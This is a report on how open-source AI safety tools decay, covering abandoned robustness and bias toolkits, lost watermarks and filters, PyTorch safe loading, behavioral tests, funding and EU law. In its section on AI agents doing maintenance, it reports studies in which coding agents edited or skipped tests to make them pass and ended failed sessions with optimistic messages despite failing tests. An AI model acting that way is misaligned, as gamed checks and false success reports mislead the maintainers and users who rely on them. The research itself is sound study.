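Automatic warnings about abandoned dependencies could help, although developers ignore tools that warn them too often. *Designing Abandabot* reports interviews with 22 maintainers about which abandoned dependencies matter to them. Four factors stood out: how deeply the package is built into the project, whether alternatives exist, how important its function is, and outside pressures. Miller (2026), in *Supporting the Sustainable Use of Open Source Software*, used these results to build a prototype that predicts which abandonments will affect a project, and tested it with 124 developers.

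This approach is less suited to safety features because it rates importance to the project. A text watermark may be connected to a server by a single setting and do little for the operator, so the prototype might reasonably rate its abandonment as unimportant unless something like a legal duty raised its priority.

### Who is misled by a decayed tool?

A developer who uses a bias test can at least open its repository. A procurement officer or auditor may see only the test's name in official guidance, and the people affected by the AI system may see only a statement that the system passed. They all rely on someone before them to have checked that the test still works.

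Official guidance can pass on a hidden weakness. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a report for the World Privacy Forum, a US research group, examined 18 "AI governance tools" from governments and international organisations. Most were guides, questionnaires or assessment frameworks rather than software. Seven of the 18 (39%) mentioned, recommended or included at least one of three methods that researchers had found unsuitable for many AI systems.

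Two of the methods, SHAP and LIME, are meant to explain a model's decisions by estimating how much each piece of input contributed. They use simple approximations that can mislead when the model is complex, and LIME can give a different explanation each time it is run on the same decision. The third method is the four-fifths rule from US employment guidelines. If an employer hires 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, the women's rate is 70% of the men's, which counts as evidence of discrimination because it is below four-fifths, or 80%. US officials treat the rule as a first check in hiring cases, but programmers have built the 80% threshold into software for other uses and other countries.

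Only one of the 18 tools appeared to name the four-fifths rule directly. Others referred to software packages that contained it, such as AI Fairness 360, so readers would have had to study the package's documentation to learn that the rule was there. Readers can miss neglected maintenance in the same way when a guide lists a package but not how well it is maintained.

The 39% figure is a generous count of faulty recommendations because a mention was enough to be counted. It includes the US Government Accountability Office for naming AI Fairness 360 as an example, and Singapore's monetary authority even though one of its documents warned that explanation methods can introduce bias. Kaye and Dixon also counted unsuitable methods rather than abandoned software, so their figure doesn't show how many official guides recommend decayed tools.

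To address that problem, they suggested that catalogues of governance tools include a section on updates and maintenance, covering how often each tool is updated and whether support is available. They adapted this proposal from the framework of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose catalogue was among the largest.

Three years later, the OECD's public *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* still doesn't show whether a tool is maintained. Entries from November 2026 give each tool's upload date, type, country and purpose. The upload date is easy to misread, because someone can add an old tool today.

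Under OECD guidance, staff will delete any initiative in the catalogue that has not been updated for two years. This could remove neglected tools, but it is unclear whether editing a catalogue entry counts as an update when the software has not changed. The OECD also selects many GitHub projects by their stars and forks, which would favour popular but inactive tools such as CleverHans. The OECD states on the page that it does not vet or endorse the tools.

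Industry lists can have the same gap. In 2024, Spisak, Greco and colleagues surveyed members of the AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and other organisations, about AI safety. Across 110 responses, members rated its importance at about 8 out of 10 on average. The article recommends more than 20 open-source projects for filtering or testing models but doesn't give their maintenance status, so even readers who care about safety would have to check each repository themselves.

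### Has anyone been hurt?

The claim that a lost safety feature caused harm has three parts: protection fell, harmful output rose, and people were hurt. Evidence for one part doesn't establish the next.

Reading or running the code is often an easy way to prove that a safety feature has failed or disappeared, as with the Keras fault and the missing Stable Diffusion XL watermark. But it can't show how many people opened a malicious file or were deceived by an unmarked picture.

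Showing that harmful output rose would require comparing what users generated before and after the loss, but the closest evidence comes from laboratory tests. Tests of safe latent diffusion suggest that a user who switched from its medium setting to the ordinary pipeline would get about twice as many flagged pictures from the same test prompts. However, the researchers chose prompts likely to produce such pictures, and nobody has published how many people switched or what they typed afterward.

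Even a real increase in harmful pictures could be hard to detect. In a hypothetical example, people generate a million pictures a month, and 10% of them come from a pipeline with a filter that cuts the harmful share from 2% to 1%. If half of those pictures lose the filter, there would be 500 more harmful pictures a month, or 0.05% of all the pictures generated.

| | Before the loss | After the loss |
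|---|---|---|
| Pictures without the filter | 900,000 | 950,000 |
| Pictures with the filter | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Harmful pictures | 19,000 | 19,500 |

Lost filters add 500 harmful pictures a month, raising the total by less than 3%. A slight change in what people ask for could raise it by about as much without anyone losing a filter, for example if the harmful share of unfiltered pictures rose from 2% to 2.06%.

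The third claim requires an identifiable victim and a chain of events linking the harm to the lost feature. PyTorch's example of the ByteDance intern comes close because it shows what can happen without restricted loading. But that attack happened before PyTorch turned on restricted loading by default, so it isn't an example of harm caused by a library losing the protection.

The link between a maintenance change and harm is clearer in a case outside AI. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024) describes how a malicious developer took over maintenance of the npm package event-stream in 2018 and added code to steal cryptocurrency. Investigators of an attack like this can look for the harmful lines and find the release that introduced them, but a missing filter may leave no suspicious line to find.

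A filter that never runs usually leaves no record. LiteLLM is a partial exception because it logs when a guardrail fails to respond, but an operator would have to keep those logs and match them to a later complaint. A missing watermark is even harder to trace, because investigators can't tell whether an unmarked fake picture came from Stable Diffusion XL without the watermark package, came from another image generator, or had its watermark removed.

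Investigators also have to ask what would have happened if the feature had kept working. Someone determined to make abusive pictures could have switched off the Stable Diffusion safety checker with one option, so its absence from a newer pipeline may have changed nothing for them. The loss matters more for people who would have left the checker on, such as a developer who never looked at the settings, and for those using that developer's software, such as a child with a drawing app. Accidental harm is therefore easier to attribute to a lost checker than deliberate abuse is.

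Given these difficulties, a lack of confirmed victims would be weak evidence that nobody was hurt. An incident database, court or regulator could have recorded a harmful picture or stolen data without mentioning the safety feature that should have prevented it.

Operators who keep their users' pictures could test the second claim directly by running the old Stable Diffusion checker on samples from before and after a move to a pipeline without a checker. The checker has known faults, so people would need to review the flagged pictures and a sample of the rest. To test the third claim, operators would also have to link particular pictures to complaints from the people those pictures harmed.

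## Which engineering practices stop a safety feature from disappearing unnoticed?

The most useful practice is to deliberately trigger the safety feature in the package that users install and check that it responds. Clear error messages, a named owner, better release notes and a stricter rule for deprecation help with losses that such a test can miss. No one appears to have compared projects that follow these practices with projects that don't, so the evidence comes mostly from individual cases. The best-documented case is PyTorch's change to how it loads model files, which made a default safer but broke some programs that depended on it.

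### Tests that trigger the feature

A behavioral test gives a safety feature a harmless input that should trigger it and checks whether it does. To test a loader, developers can make a model file whose hidden code only creates an empty file. The loader passes if it refuses to open the model and the empty file never appears. To test Stable Diffusion's safety checker, they could give it one of its 17 stored embeddings instead of the embedding of a picture. The stored embedding matches a forbidden concept perfectly, so a working checker will block it. This way, the developers don't need to keep explicit pictures in the repository.

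A test for the Stable Diffusion XL watermark could work like this:

```
expected = the pipeline's fixed sequence of 48 bits

for each install in (basic, basic + watermark package):
    create a clean environment with the published package
    load the pipeline with its default settings
    picture = generate("a bowl of fruit")

    if the pipeline stopped and named the missing package:
        pass this install
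    otherwise:
        count how many of the 48 bits in picture match expected
        fail unless at least 40 match

control = generate("a bowl of fruit") with the watermark turned off
fail if 40 or more bits in control match expected
```

A test that checks the pipeline's output for a watermark would fail on the basic install, because the pipeline returns an unmarked picture without an error. The detector has to run in a separate environment because the same package both reads and adds the watermark. If that package were installed next to the pipeline, the pipeline would mark its pictures and the test would not detect the fault.

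The threshold of 40 allows a few misread bits. If the bits read from an unmarked picture were random, 40 or more would match less than twice in a million tries. They may not be random, so the control checks that the detector finds no watermark in an unmarked picture. The control also catches a broken detector that always reports a match.

A test that checks only whether the watermark function exists in the library would miss most of the ways the watermark can fail.

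| What goes wrong | Test that the function exists | Behavioral test |
|---|---|---|
| A maintainer deletes the function | Caught | Caught |
| The watermark package is missing | Missed | Caught |
| The pipeline no longer calls the function | Missed | Caught |
| A maintainer turns the watermark off by default | Missed | Caught |
| A new pipeline has no watermark | Missed | Caught only if someone runs the test on the new pipeline |

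Hugging Face's Transformers library had a fault of this kind. Its Trainer class can resume interrupted training from a checkpoint, which includes a file with the state of the random number generator. The Trainer opened this file inside a wrapper called safe_globals, which looked like a safeguard. The repair record, transformers' *Fix unsafe torch.load() in _load_rng_state allowing arbitrary code execution*, explains that the wrapper did nothing with PyTorch versions below 2.6. A malicious file could therefore run arbitrary code, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-1839*.

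Checking that the wrapper was present would not have revealed the fault. A test with a harmless trigger file would have caught it, but only on PyTorch versions before 2.6, because later versions block such files by default. Developers therefore need to run behavioral tests on both the oldest and newest supported versions of each dependency.

Some evidence also supports testing the installed package and not just the code in the repository. *RepoRescue* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 34 abandoned Python packages that passed their original tests after AI agents had repaired them. When the packages were installed in clean environments and used in realistic programs, seven failed, for reasons including data files missing from the clean install and broken features that the original tests had never covered.

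At least one AI library tests its safe loading automatically. Ultralytics, which develops the YOLO image-recognition models, added a test that performs 32 restricted loads at the same time, according to its *New Release*. The test seems to check that safe loading works when many loads run at once, not that it blocks a malicious file. Reliability is also worth testing, since users are likely to turn off a safe mode that fails at random.

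Behavioral tests need little compute if developers run them on a miniature model. The model's pictures can be meaningless as long as they are large enough to carry the watermark. The number of combinations is a bigger problem. Testing 60 pipelines with two kinds of install and two versions of PyTorch would take 240 runs, so a project might test a few pipelines whenever the code changes and the rest once a week.

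### Errors, owners and release notes

If the watermark package is missing, the pipeline could stop with an error that identifies the package to install. The first affected user would then notice the problem, and the maintainers would probably hear about it soon.

PyTorch fails closed when its restricted mode can't open a file, raising an error instead of loading it. The error message, which a user posted in the forum thread *UnpicklingError when loading a trained model*, describes what changed in version 2.6 and lists two ways to open the file, both recommended only if the file comes from a trusted source. But the first option listed is to turn the restriction off. The user had already tried to approve one of the file's functions by hand and still got the error, and someone in that position may well choose that option. A better message would list the safer option first.

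A named owner can protect a safety feature from a well-meant clean-up. GitHub lets a project list owners for particular files and asks them to review any change to those files. An owner of Safe Stable Diffusion could have asked for an explanation or a suggested alternative before its tests ended. Reviews cause some delay, and the arrangement fails if the only owner leaves, so a project would need at least two. PyTorch did something similar for its new loading default when mikaylagawarecki, who announced it, gave users a personal contact for problems. That arrangement covered only one change, but a safety feature needs an owner for as long as it exists.

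A separate changelog heading for safety would help users find changes that maintainers now list among unrelated ones, such as the end of testing for old pipelines in Diffusers. PyTorch comes close to this practice, with separate headings for deprecations and security in the 2.12.0 release notes. The 2.13.0 notes have no security heading, so readers can't tell whether there was nothing to report or nobody filled in the section. If maintainers kept the heading in every release and wrote "None" under it when it applied, readers would know there was nothing to report.

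Listing safety changes under their own heading in the release notes takes only minutes per release, but the person writing the notes has to recognise which changes affect safety. A project could automate part of this by labelling every change to a file that has a safety owner.

### A rule for deprecating safety features

A project could also require three things before its maintainers deprecate a safety feature or stop testing it:

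- **A tested replacement.** The replacement has to pass the behavioral tests of the old feature. For Safe Stable Diffusion, the obvious candidate was a negative prompt.
- **A notice period.** Users need a date or version number, and enough time to move. Two releases might be a reasonable minimum.
- **A list of affected users.** Maintainers can contact the projects they find in public code and ask other users to come forward.

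The rule would catch features that maintainers drop in a general clean-up and sample code that nobody has tested as a replacement. It would also make maintainers keep some features they have good reason to drop. A strict rule might discourage them from accepting new safety features, since each would bring a lasting obligation. An exception could let them withdraw a filter that no longer works if they publish the test results and say that no replacement exists.

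PyTorch's developers followed much of this procedure when they changed how the library loads models, although they were strengthening a protection rather than removing one. They gave notice, offered a way to keep using most affected files, and published a tool called TorchFix that finds the places in a program that don't set the loading option. A tool like this lets users, including those with private code, check whether a change affects them.

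### How PyTorch made safe loading the default

PyTorch's restricted mode guards against code hidden in pickle files by letting a file use only functions and classes on an approved list. The developers introduced it in version 1.13, in late 2022, according to *PickleBall* (2025), a paper on safer ways to load models. Users had to turn it on themselves for more than two years.

The developers began warning about the new default in version 2.4, released in July 2024. They made the switch in version 2.6, released on 29 January 2025, according to *Weekly Project News*. Users had about six months' notice. The release announcement described the change as one that would break older programs and linked to further instructions.

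Files containing only a model's weights opened as before, but files containing a complete model object did not, nor did some files containing NumPy arrays or other extra objects. Users could approve the functions and classes that a trusted file needed, or turn the restriction off for that file.

Some downstream libraries turned off PyTorch's loading restriction for all their users. The loading function in Flair, a text-analysis library, disables the restriction because Flair's models use functions missing from PyTorch's approved list. *PickleBall* attributes such decisions to convenience and pressure from users.

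PyTorch Lightning, a popular library for training models, loaded checkpoints without requesting the restricted mode in its own versions up to 2.6.0. OSV's *CVE-2026-31221* (2026) rates the severity of this fault at 8.8 out of 10. A library that leaves the option unset relies on the default in the user's version of PyTorch. ONNX Runtime's developers avoided this in two of their scripts by making them explicitly prefer the restricted mode, as onnxruntime's *Use weights_only for torch.load checkpoints* records.

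In April 2025, OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) disclosed a critical flaw, with a severity of 9.3, in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier that let an attacker run code even when the user had turned the restricted mode on. Users who relied on that mode in those versions had been exposed without knowing it. PyTorch's developers had already fixed the flaw in 2.6.0, so the new default never had it.

Downstream, vLLM's developers had relied on the same restricted mode, turning it on in response to an earlier vulnerability. According to Averlon's *GHSA-ggpf-24jw-3fcw*, a copy of vLLM's security notice, this did not solve the problem for people using PyTorch versions before 2.6.0.

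A behavioral test with an ordinary trigger file would probably have missed the flaw, because the restricted mode blocked the usual kind of attack. These tests can show that a protection runs, but finding new ways around it takes security research.

The new default has needed repairs too. According to OSV, the memory-corruption flaw that PyTorch's developers fixed in version 2.10.0 affected every release from 2.6.0 to 2.9.1. So for about a year after the switch, a crafted file could still get past the protection most users had by default.

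### What downstream users can record

Companies increasingly keep a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in an application. Zorz (2026) points out in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* that this list doesn't show whether anyone maintains those components. Most open-source applications don't come with such a list.

Owotogbe and colleagues propose adding maintenance information to the equivalent lists for AI systems, which also cover models and datasets. An entry for CleverHans might look like this:

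| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Repository | The address of CleverHans on GitHub |
| Version | The exact commit that the team installed |
| Supported frameworks | The versions of PyTorch or TensorFlow it works with |
| Maintenance state | Inactive |
| Date of that finding | 21 January 2026 |
| Rule | No commit to the main branch in the past 180 days |
| Known limitations | Last commit in 2023, so it lacks later attacks |

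The date and the rule matter because a tool can be inactive under one rule and active under another. Owotogbe and colleagues also advise organisations to keep a copy of the environment in which they ran a test, watch for upstream changes, and plan how they would replace a tool or support it themselves.

Someone has to keep the entries current. The maintenance state describes a whole repository, so a team should also record the date and result of its latest behavioral test for each safety feature it relies on.

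### What a maintenance score measures

Users can fill in part of the record automatically with the OpenSSF Scorecard, a free tool from the Open Source Security Foundation that runs 18 security checks on a repository and scores each from 0 to 10. *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard for GitHub Repositories* (Tsakpinis, Ergülec and colleagues, 2026) explains the "Maintained" check. An archived repository gets 0, and one with at least one commit a week over the past 90 days gets 10. A project can also earn part of the score when its members reply to issues.

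The check's window is half as long as the one Owotogbe and colleagues used, so it is even more likely to give low scores to finished or slow-moving tools. In a study of PyPI and npm that Tsakpinis and colleagues cite, 75.9% of packages scored 0. Within that group, the score can't separate abandoned packages from those that rarely need changes. OpenSSF suggests that users may prefer to check directly whether a repository is archived.

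A high maintenance score can also be misleading. In January 2026, the numerical library NumPy scored 10 for maintenance and 0 on the check for known, unfixed vulnerabilities. The maintenance check counts commits regardless of what they change, so a repository could score 10 with one routine automated update a week, even if its content filter had stopped working.

The score describes only the recent past, so Tsakpinis and colleagues tried to predict it up to six months ahead, using 3,220 repositories linked to the most central libraries on PyPI. When they grouped the scores into low, moderate and high, accuracy exceeded 95%. Accuracy may be this high partly because busy projects usually stay busy, in which case always predicting "no change" would also do well. For someone choosing a safety tool, overall accuracy matters less than whether the forecast identifies the few projects about to decline.

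### Can AI agents do the maintenance?

AI agents can now do much of the routine work that leads maintainers to neglect a project. In *AI made open source fun again*, Balter (2026) describes reviving a WordPress plugin he started in 2011. He made four commits in 2024. By early November 2026, the plugin had 756 commits for the year, 478 of them from agents working for him, and he read every change they made. Balter knew the code well and had an experienced co-maintainer, so his success doesn't show what agents would do with a safety tool whose authors have left.

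Lin and colleagues tested something closer to that. They collected 193 Python repositories that had worked in their original environments but failed with Python 3.13 and current dependencies. Some were unmaintained, and others were old snapshots of active projects. The agents had to make the original tests pass again without editing them. The best system, GPT-5.2 running in OpenAI's Codex, succeeded on 51.8% of the repositories.

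Many agents broke the rule about editing tests. The other four systems ran different models in Anthropic's Claude Code, and 38% to 53% of their apparent successes depended on changes to the tests. About 90% of these edits were plausible updates, such as replacing an outdated testing library, but the rest made a test easier to pass or skipped it. The success rate of one model, Kimi K2.5, fell from 44.6% to 22.8% when the researchers removed the edits afterward, but reached 41.5% when they blocked test edits from the start, because the agent then repaired code it had previously left alone.

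A project that uses coding agents should prevent them from editing its safety tests. Otherwise an agent that can't get a content filter to work with a new version of PyTorch might remove the test that shows the filter is broken.

Even a successful repair can introduce new faults. Lin and colleagues tried 34 repaired packages in realistic programs. Twenty-two worked, but the repairs had damaged other behavior in five of them. Only 12 of the 34 had a repair that addressed the original problem and passed every further check. One kind of damage was code that caught every error and carried on, which is how a guardrail can fail open. The researchers also estimated that, depending on the system, agents ended 32% to 76% of failed sessions with an optimistic message even though tests were visibly failing.

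Agents had similar results on a narrower job, adapting a program to a new version of one dependency. In *Update from Hell*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 203 upgrades that had required human repairs. The best combination, GPT-5.5 in GitHub's Copilot tool, completed 100 (49.3%). With extra instructions to read the migration guide, search the whole repository and test the result, it completed about 57%. The most common error, in 36.5% of failed runs, was updating only some of the affected code. In 31.5% of failed runs, the program ran but did the wrong thing. Only ten of the upgrades were in Python, so the results are weak evidence about Python AI libraries.

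Companies have released stronger models since these experiments, including GPT-6 Astra, which Luo and colleagues used to settle disagreements about why agents had failed. Current agents would probably complete more of the tasks, but developers using them would still need tests that cover the safety feature. Luo and colleagues mention an automated upgrade at Spotify in September 2026 that passed the company's existing checks and then failed for users.

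Someone also has to review what the agents produce. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises research which found that maintainers of popular repositories accept agents' pull requests less often than people's. Common reasons for rejection are that reviewers abandon the pull request, it duplicates another, or it fails the project's tests.

Filtering AI findings before they reach maintainers can reduce the maintainers' workload. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. A small team could manage the average of about 16 reports per project, but the two companies had to do the checking.

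An agent could probably do much of the compatibility work needed to revive an inactive robustness tool, since similar work fills the issue lists of active tools. But making an old tool run on current PyTorch doesn't update its attacks. An agent could also add newer attacks, though someone who knows the field would have to check that they were strong enough to give a meaningful result.

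## Which funding, governance and legal arrangements keep safety tools maintained?

People need time and authority to run behavioral tests, serve as named owners and enforce notice periods. A foundation can host a safety tool permanently, a sponsor can pay for the work, and a law can make companies responsible for some of it.

The evidence that foundations keep safety tools maintained is mixed. IBM placed three toolkits with the same foundation on the same day in 2020, and by mid-2025 only one still had much activity. Maintenance funding may matter more, but it runs out. The two most relevant EU laws put most of their duties on companies, and neither would require the maintainers of a free library to keep a content filter.

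### Three IBM toolkits in one foundation

AI Fairness 360 measures and reduces bias, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox tests models against attacks, and AI Explainability 360 helps people understand a model's predictions. LF AI (2020), a branch of the Linux Foundation now called LF AI & Data, announced that it had taken on all three as incubation projects, a level below "graduated". Its project register on GitHub lists the same three proposers for each project and an acceptance date of 18 June 2020.

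LF AI & Data provided the projects it hosted with services rather than programmers. In a later announcement, it lists help with project management, events, legal questions and marketing, but doesn't mention paying anyone to write or test code, so companies, universities and volunteers still had to do that work.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox graduated from incubation in February 2022. The foundation cited its wide adoption, steady contributions from several organisations, and documented rules for running the project. The other two toolkits had an 18-month milestone in December 2021 but were still in incubation when the foundation stopped updating its register in October 2024.

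The toolkits' activity had also diverged. *GitHub / Trusted-AI / adversarial-robustness-toolbox issue stats* and *GitHub / Trusted-AI / AIX360 issue stats*, both from ecosyste.ms, give yearly counts for two of them. An August 2025 OpenSSF Scorecard, reproduced by ecosyste.ms, gave the AI Fairness 360 repository 0 out of 10 for maintenance.

| | Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | AI Fairness 360 | AI Explainability 360 |
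|---|---|---|---|
| Joined the foundation | 18 June 2020 | 18 June 2020 | 18 June 2020 |
| Level in October 2024 | Graduated | Incubation | Incubation |
| Activity up to mid-2025 | 135 pull requests in a year | No commits or issue activity in 90 days | 4 pull requests in a year |

Hosting alone therefore doesn't keep a tool active. It doesn't seem to have led to more frequent releases of AI Fairness 360 either. According to the release dates in piwheels' *aif360*, IBM's team published eight versions, including one pre-release, in the 21 months before the toolkit joined the foundation. Only four followed, the last in April 2024. The foundation may have had nothing to do with the slowdown, since new software often changes quickly at first.

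Some robustness tools have also survived without this foundation. SecML Malware and SecML-Torch were both active in January 2026, and neither appears in the foundation's register.

Graduation is a poor measure of how much foundation hosting helps a project, because a project must already be doing well to graduate. Graduated projects would be healthier than ordinary ones even if the foundation had done nothing for them. A fairer study would follow projects from before they joined a foundation and compare them with similar projects that never joined.

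### The military research contract

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox also had partial support from DARPA, the US military's research agency, according to its PyPI page, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) v1.20*. The contract number, HR001120C0013, shows that the contract dates from fiscal year 2020. The toolbox therefore gained a foundation and a research contract at about the same time, and either could explain its later activity.

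The money came through a programme on protecting AI systems from deception. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* lists IBM, the University of Chicago, Google Research, MITRE and Two Six Technologies among the participants. DARPA's Draper told Air & Space Forces Magazine for *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* that the programme built on the toolbox, an existing IBM library, and "made it better".

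If AI Fairness 360 had no comparable funding, money would explain the difference between the toolkits better than hosting does. Outside interest may also explain it, since companies that depend on a library have a reason to contribute fixes. When the toolbox graduated, people from Intel, General Motors, Microsoft and several universities were using it or contributing to it, and Microsoft had built a testing tool, Counterfit, on frameworks like it.

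### The toolbox goes quiet

Owotogbe and colleagues counted the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox as active on 21 January 2026, under a rule that classes a project as inactive after 180 days without a commit. According to beam's *Is Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox still actively maintained?* (2026), the last commit was on 13 November 2025, and there had been no other when beam checked in May. With no further commits, the toolbox became inactive under the study's rule on 12 May 2026.

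AI Fairness 360's repository, by contrast, received new code in June 2026. The change may have been only an automated update, but on that date the supposedly dormant toolkit had changed more recently than the graduated one. A single check of either project could easily mislead someone choosing a tool.

The automatic ratings disagree as well. beam classifies the toolbox as "dying". LFX Insights' *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, the Linux Foundation's own health page, labels it "active" and describes its commits as consistent and its releases as regular. The same page scores it 43 out of 65 and lists the slow pace of development as lowering the score. The page has no date, so the label may describe a busier period.

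Automated contributions also make the toolbox's maintenance hard to rate. By mid-2025, bots had opened 207 of its 372 pull requests (56%), so the raw totals overstate how much attention people were giving it. Nesbitt calls a project where every commit comes from a bot a "benevolent zombie". The toolbox was not in that extreme state, since people had opened the other 165 pull requests.

On 12 May 2026, the day the toolbox's quiet period reached the 180-day limit, the US government published a vulnerability in it. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-31229 Detail* (2026), the component that runs robustness tests on the pipeline system Kubeflow opens model files without explicitly turning on PyTorch's restricted loading mode. An attacker who can put a crafted file where the pipeline loads models from can run code on the tester's machine. If the component leaves the option unset, the usual attack should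 work only with PyTorch versions before 2.6.

The flaw affects every version up to 1.20.1, the July 2025 release that pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page lists as the latest. The package was downloaded about 27,700 times in 30 days, some by automated systems. Red Hat (2026) rated the flaw as high severity and had not recorded a fixed version by 8 July.

The repair may need only one changed line, but somebody has to write it, review it and publish a new release. None of the foundation's listed services covers that work. LFX Insights lists three active maintainers who can accept changes, so the project doesn't depend on a single person, though they may just have other work.

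### Is a dormant project better off in a foundation?

Foundation hosting may make a neglected tool look maintained. LFX Insights' *LF AI & Data* marks four of the foundation's projects as archived, but not AI Fairness 360 or AI Explainability 360. It lists these two beside busy projects such as ONNX and gives each project's all-time contributor count, which doesn't fall when people leave. The count for AI Fairness 360 is 389.

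The best argument for foundations is that they can look after a project between maintainers. A foundation that controls the repository and the name can appoint someone new when the old team leaves, whereas nobody else may be able to take over a tool in a former student's personal account. This helps even if the tool is dormant, but users need to know which tools are dormant. A foundation could show the dates of the last release and the last human commit beside each project, and ask the maintainers once a year whether they are still active.

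Hosting also doesn't oblige maintainers to keep every feature, and it probably shouldn't. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) has 74 attacks and 37 defences to maintain, by Owotogbe and colleagues' count, while LLMart, another active tool, has six attacks and no defences. In version 1.20.0, ART's maintainers dropped two old frameworks, TensorFlow 1 and MXNet, along with the tools and attacks that worked only with them. NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* lists these changes under "Removed" and makes the reason clear, so someone who needed one of those attacks could at least find out what had happened to it.

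### Handing a tool to new people

Volunteers who are ready to take over an abandoned project may be unable to, because only the missing maintainer's account can publish new versions. Nesbitt calls this a "succession deadlock". Python's package index can transfer an abandoned name, but this requires either the old maintainer's consent or a dispute that can last months, so volunteers often find it quicker to copy the code and publish it under a new name.

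When a volunteer maintains a fork under a new name, as with LLM Guard, the original project's users don't receive its repairs as an ordinary update. The volunteer would need the original name to send them that way.

A project that still has developers can also stall if none of them can publish releases. Nesbitt describes projects where fixes reach the repository but cannot be released, because the only account with permission belonged to a former employee or a company that has closed. If this happened to a content filter, the fix would be on GitHub, but the version users install would still be broken.

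A successful handover needs more than the right password:

- The licence has to allow others to change and share the code. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox uses the permissive MIT licence, so anyone could continue it.
- Somebody has to understand the code. Nesbitt warns that numerical software is especially vulnerable when its author leaves, because the hard part is often an algorithm that one person took from a paper and never explained. Safe latent diffusion and many robustness attacks are algorithms of this sort.
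- The new maintainers need time, which usually means that somebody pays them.

Armory, a testing platform from the same DARPA programme, had most of these advantages. In 2023 its developers at Two Six Labs began a new version for the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. They had funding from a new sponsor and started from a copy of the old code, which they already understood. The company's *Open Source Strategy* sets out a plan to replace the public version with the new one by the end of that year and to limit the old one mostly to bug fixes and minor releases.

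The project was easier to hand over than a safety tool passed from a stranger to a volunteer, because its developers stayed and only its sponsor changed.

### Who pays, and for how long?

The Armory case also shows how a sponsor can steer a project. The developers kept the new version on a closed server, where the public could not see or use it, because the Pentagon office had not yet decided how to handle open source. A sponsor can also influence what a tool tests, since a military agency may care most about attackers who deceive a model, while a hospital may care more about poor-quality scans.

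A permissive licence limits a sponsor's influence, since users who disagree can fork the public code. Few will have the money to maintain a fork, so a second sponsor with different interests is better protection. But a project without a demanding sponsor often has no sponsor at all, and Armory's users would probably rather have waited a few months for a new version than never have had one.

The more common danger is that funding ends. Nesbitt uses "funding cliff" for a project that grew while a grant paid for full-time work, and was then maintained only on evenings and weekends. The funder's logo usually stays on the project's page, so the project still looks sponsored. DARPA's name on the toolbox's page likewise doesn't show whether the agency is still paying.

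Spreading a grant over more years can reduce the damage. In a hypothetical case, a tool needs six hours of upkeep a week, volunteers provide three, and a grant pays for one developer for a year.

| How the grant is spent | Hours a week in year 1 | Hours a week in years 2 to 5 | Upkeep needed after year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full time for one year | 43 | 3 | 10, because of new features |
| One day a week for five years | 11 | 11 | 6 |

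Both plans pay for the same number of hours. The first produces more features, but from the second year the tool gets less than a third of the upkeep it needs. The second adds much less but keeps the tool working for five years. Funders who want a visible result will tend to prefer the first plan, and a badly outdated tool may need it. For a filter or bias test that already works, the second is usually the better use of the money.

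Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, a public body, funds the maintenance of widely used open-source software, most of it basic infrastructure rather than AI safety tools. ROOST, founded in 2025, is more relevant because it maintains open-source tools for online safety. *awesome-safety-tools* lists ROOST's rules engine, Osprey, which websites can use to detect abuse as it happens.

It is too early to judge ROOST by whether its tools last. Half of the robustness tools in Owotogbe and colleagues' study stayed active for more than three years, so surviving for two years is not unusual. Unlike Palo Alto Networks with LLM Guard, ROOST has no commercial product that competes with its free tools, so its model removes one weakness of company ownership.

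### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security rules for software and connected devices supplied commercially in the EU. Most of its duties fall on manufacturers, who must design products securely, list the main components, and fix vulnerabilities during a support period that normally lasts at least five years.

Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that builds an open-source library into a product has to check that the library doesn't make the product insecure. If it finds a vulnerability in the library, it has to tell the maintainers and fix the problem in its own product. If it writes a fix, it has to share the code with the maintainers. As adopted, the Act requires manufacturers, from 11 September 2026, to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027.

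The Act treats open-source developers more lightly:

- People who only contribute code to a project that somebody else is responsible for have no duties under it.
- Free software is also outside the Act if its developers don't supply it as part of a commercial activity.
- An "open-source software steward" is an organisation that gives lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use. Stewards need a security policy, and they have to cooperate with the authorities and report some exploited vulnerabilities. Regulators can't fine them.

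The Linux Foundation would probably count as a steward for many of its projects, but that status would not require it to pay for new features or keep a dormant tool compatible with PyTorch.

A company that sells a testing product containing the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox component with the loading flaw will have to deal with the flaw once the Act's main duties apply, even if the toolbox's maintainers never publish a fix. A bank that runs the toolbox on its own models has no such duty under the Act, because it isn't selling the toolbox.

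### The AI Act's duty to mark content

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate pictures, sound, video or text to mark the output so that software can recognise it as machine-made. A provider is a person or organisation that develops such a system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. The marking must be as effective and robust as is technically feasible. The requirement doesn't apply to systems that only help with standard editing or that don't substantially change the user's input.

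The Act's general exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover this duty, so a free image generator has to mark its pictures too. The duty was originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed extra time for systems already on the market by that August. Their providers should check the current text for the deadline.

Libraries like Diffusers and vLLM are usually only one part of such a system, and they run models that other people choose. The duty to mark the output would normally fall on the company that offers the finished generator, and that company can choose how to mark it.

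| Feature | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act's marking duty |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarks for pictures and text | Doesn't require them | Providers must mark output, by any suitable method |
| Safe loading of model files | Manufacturers must deal with flaws in what they sell | Doesn't apply |
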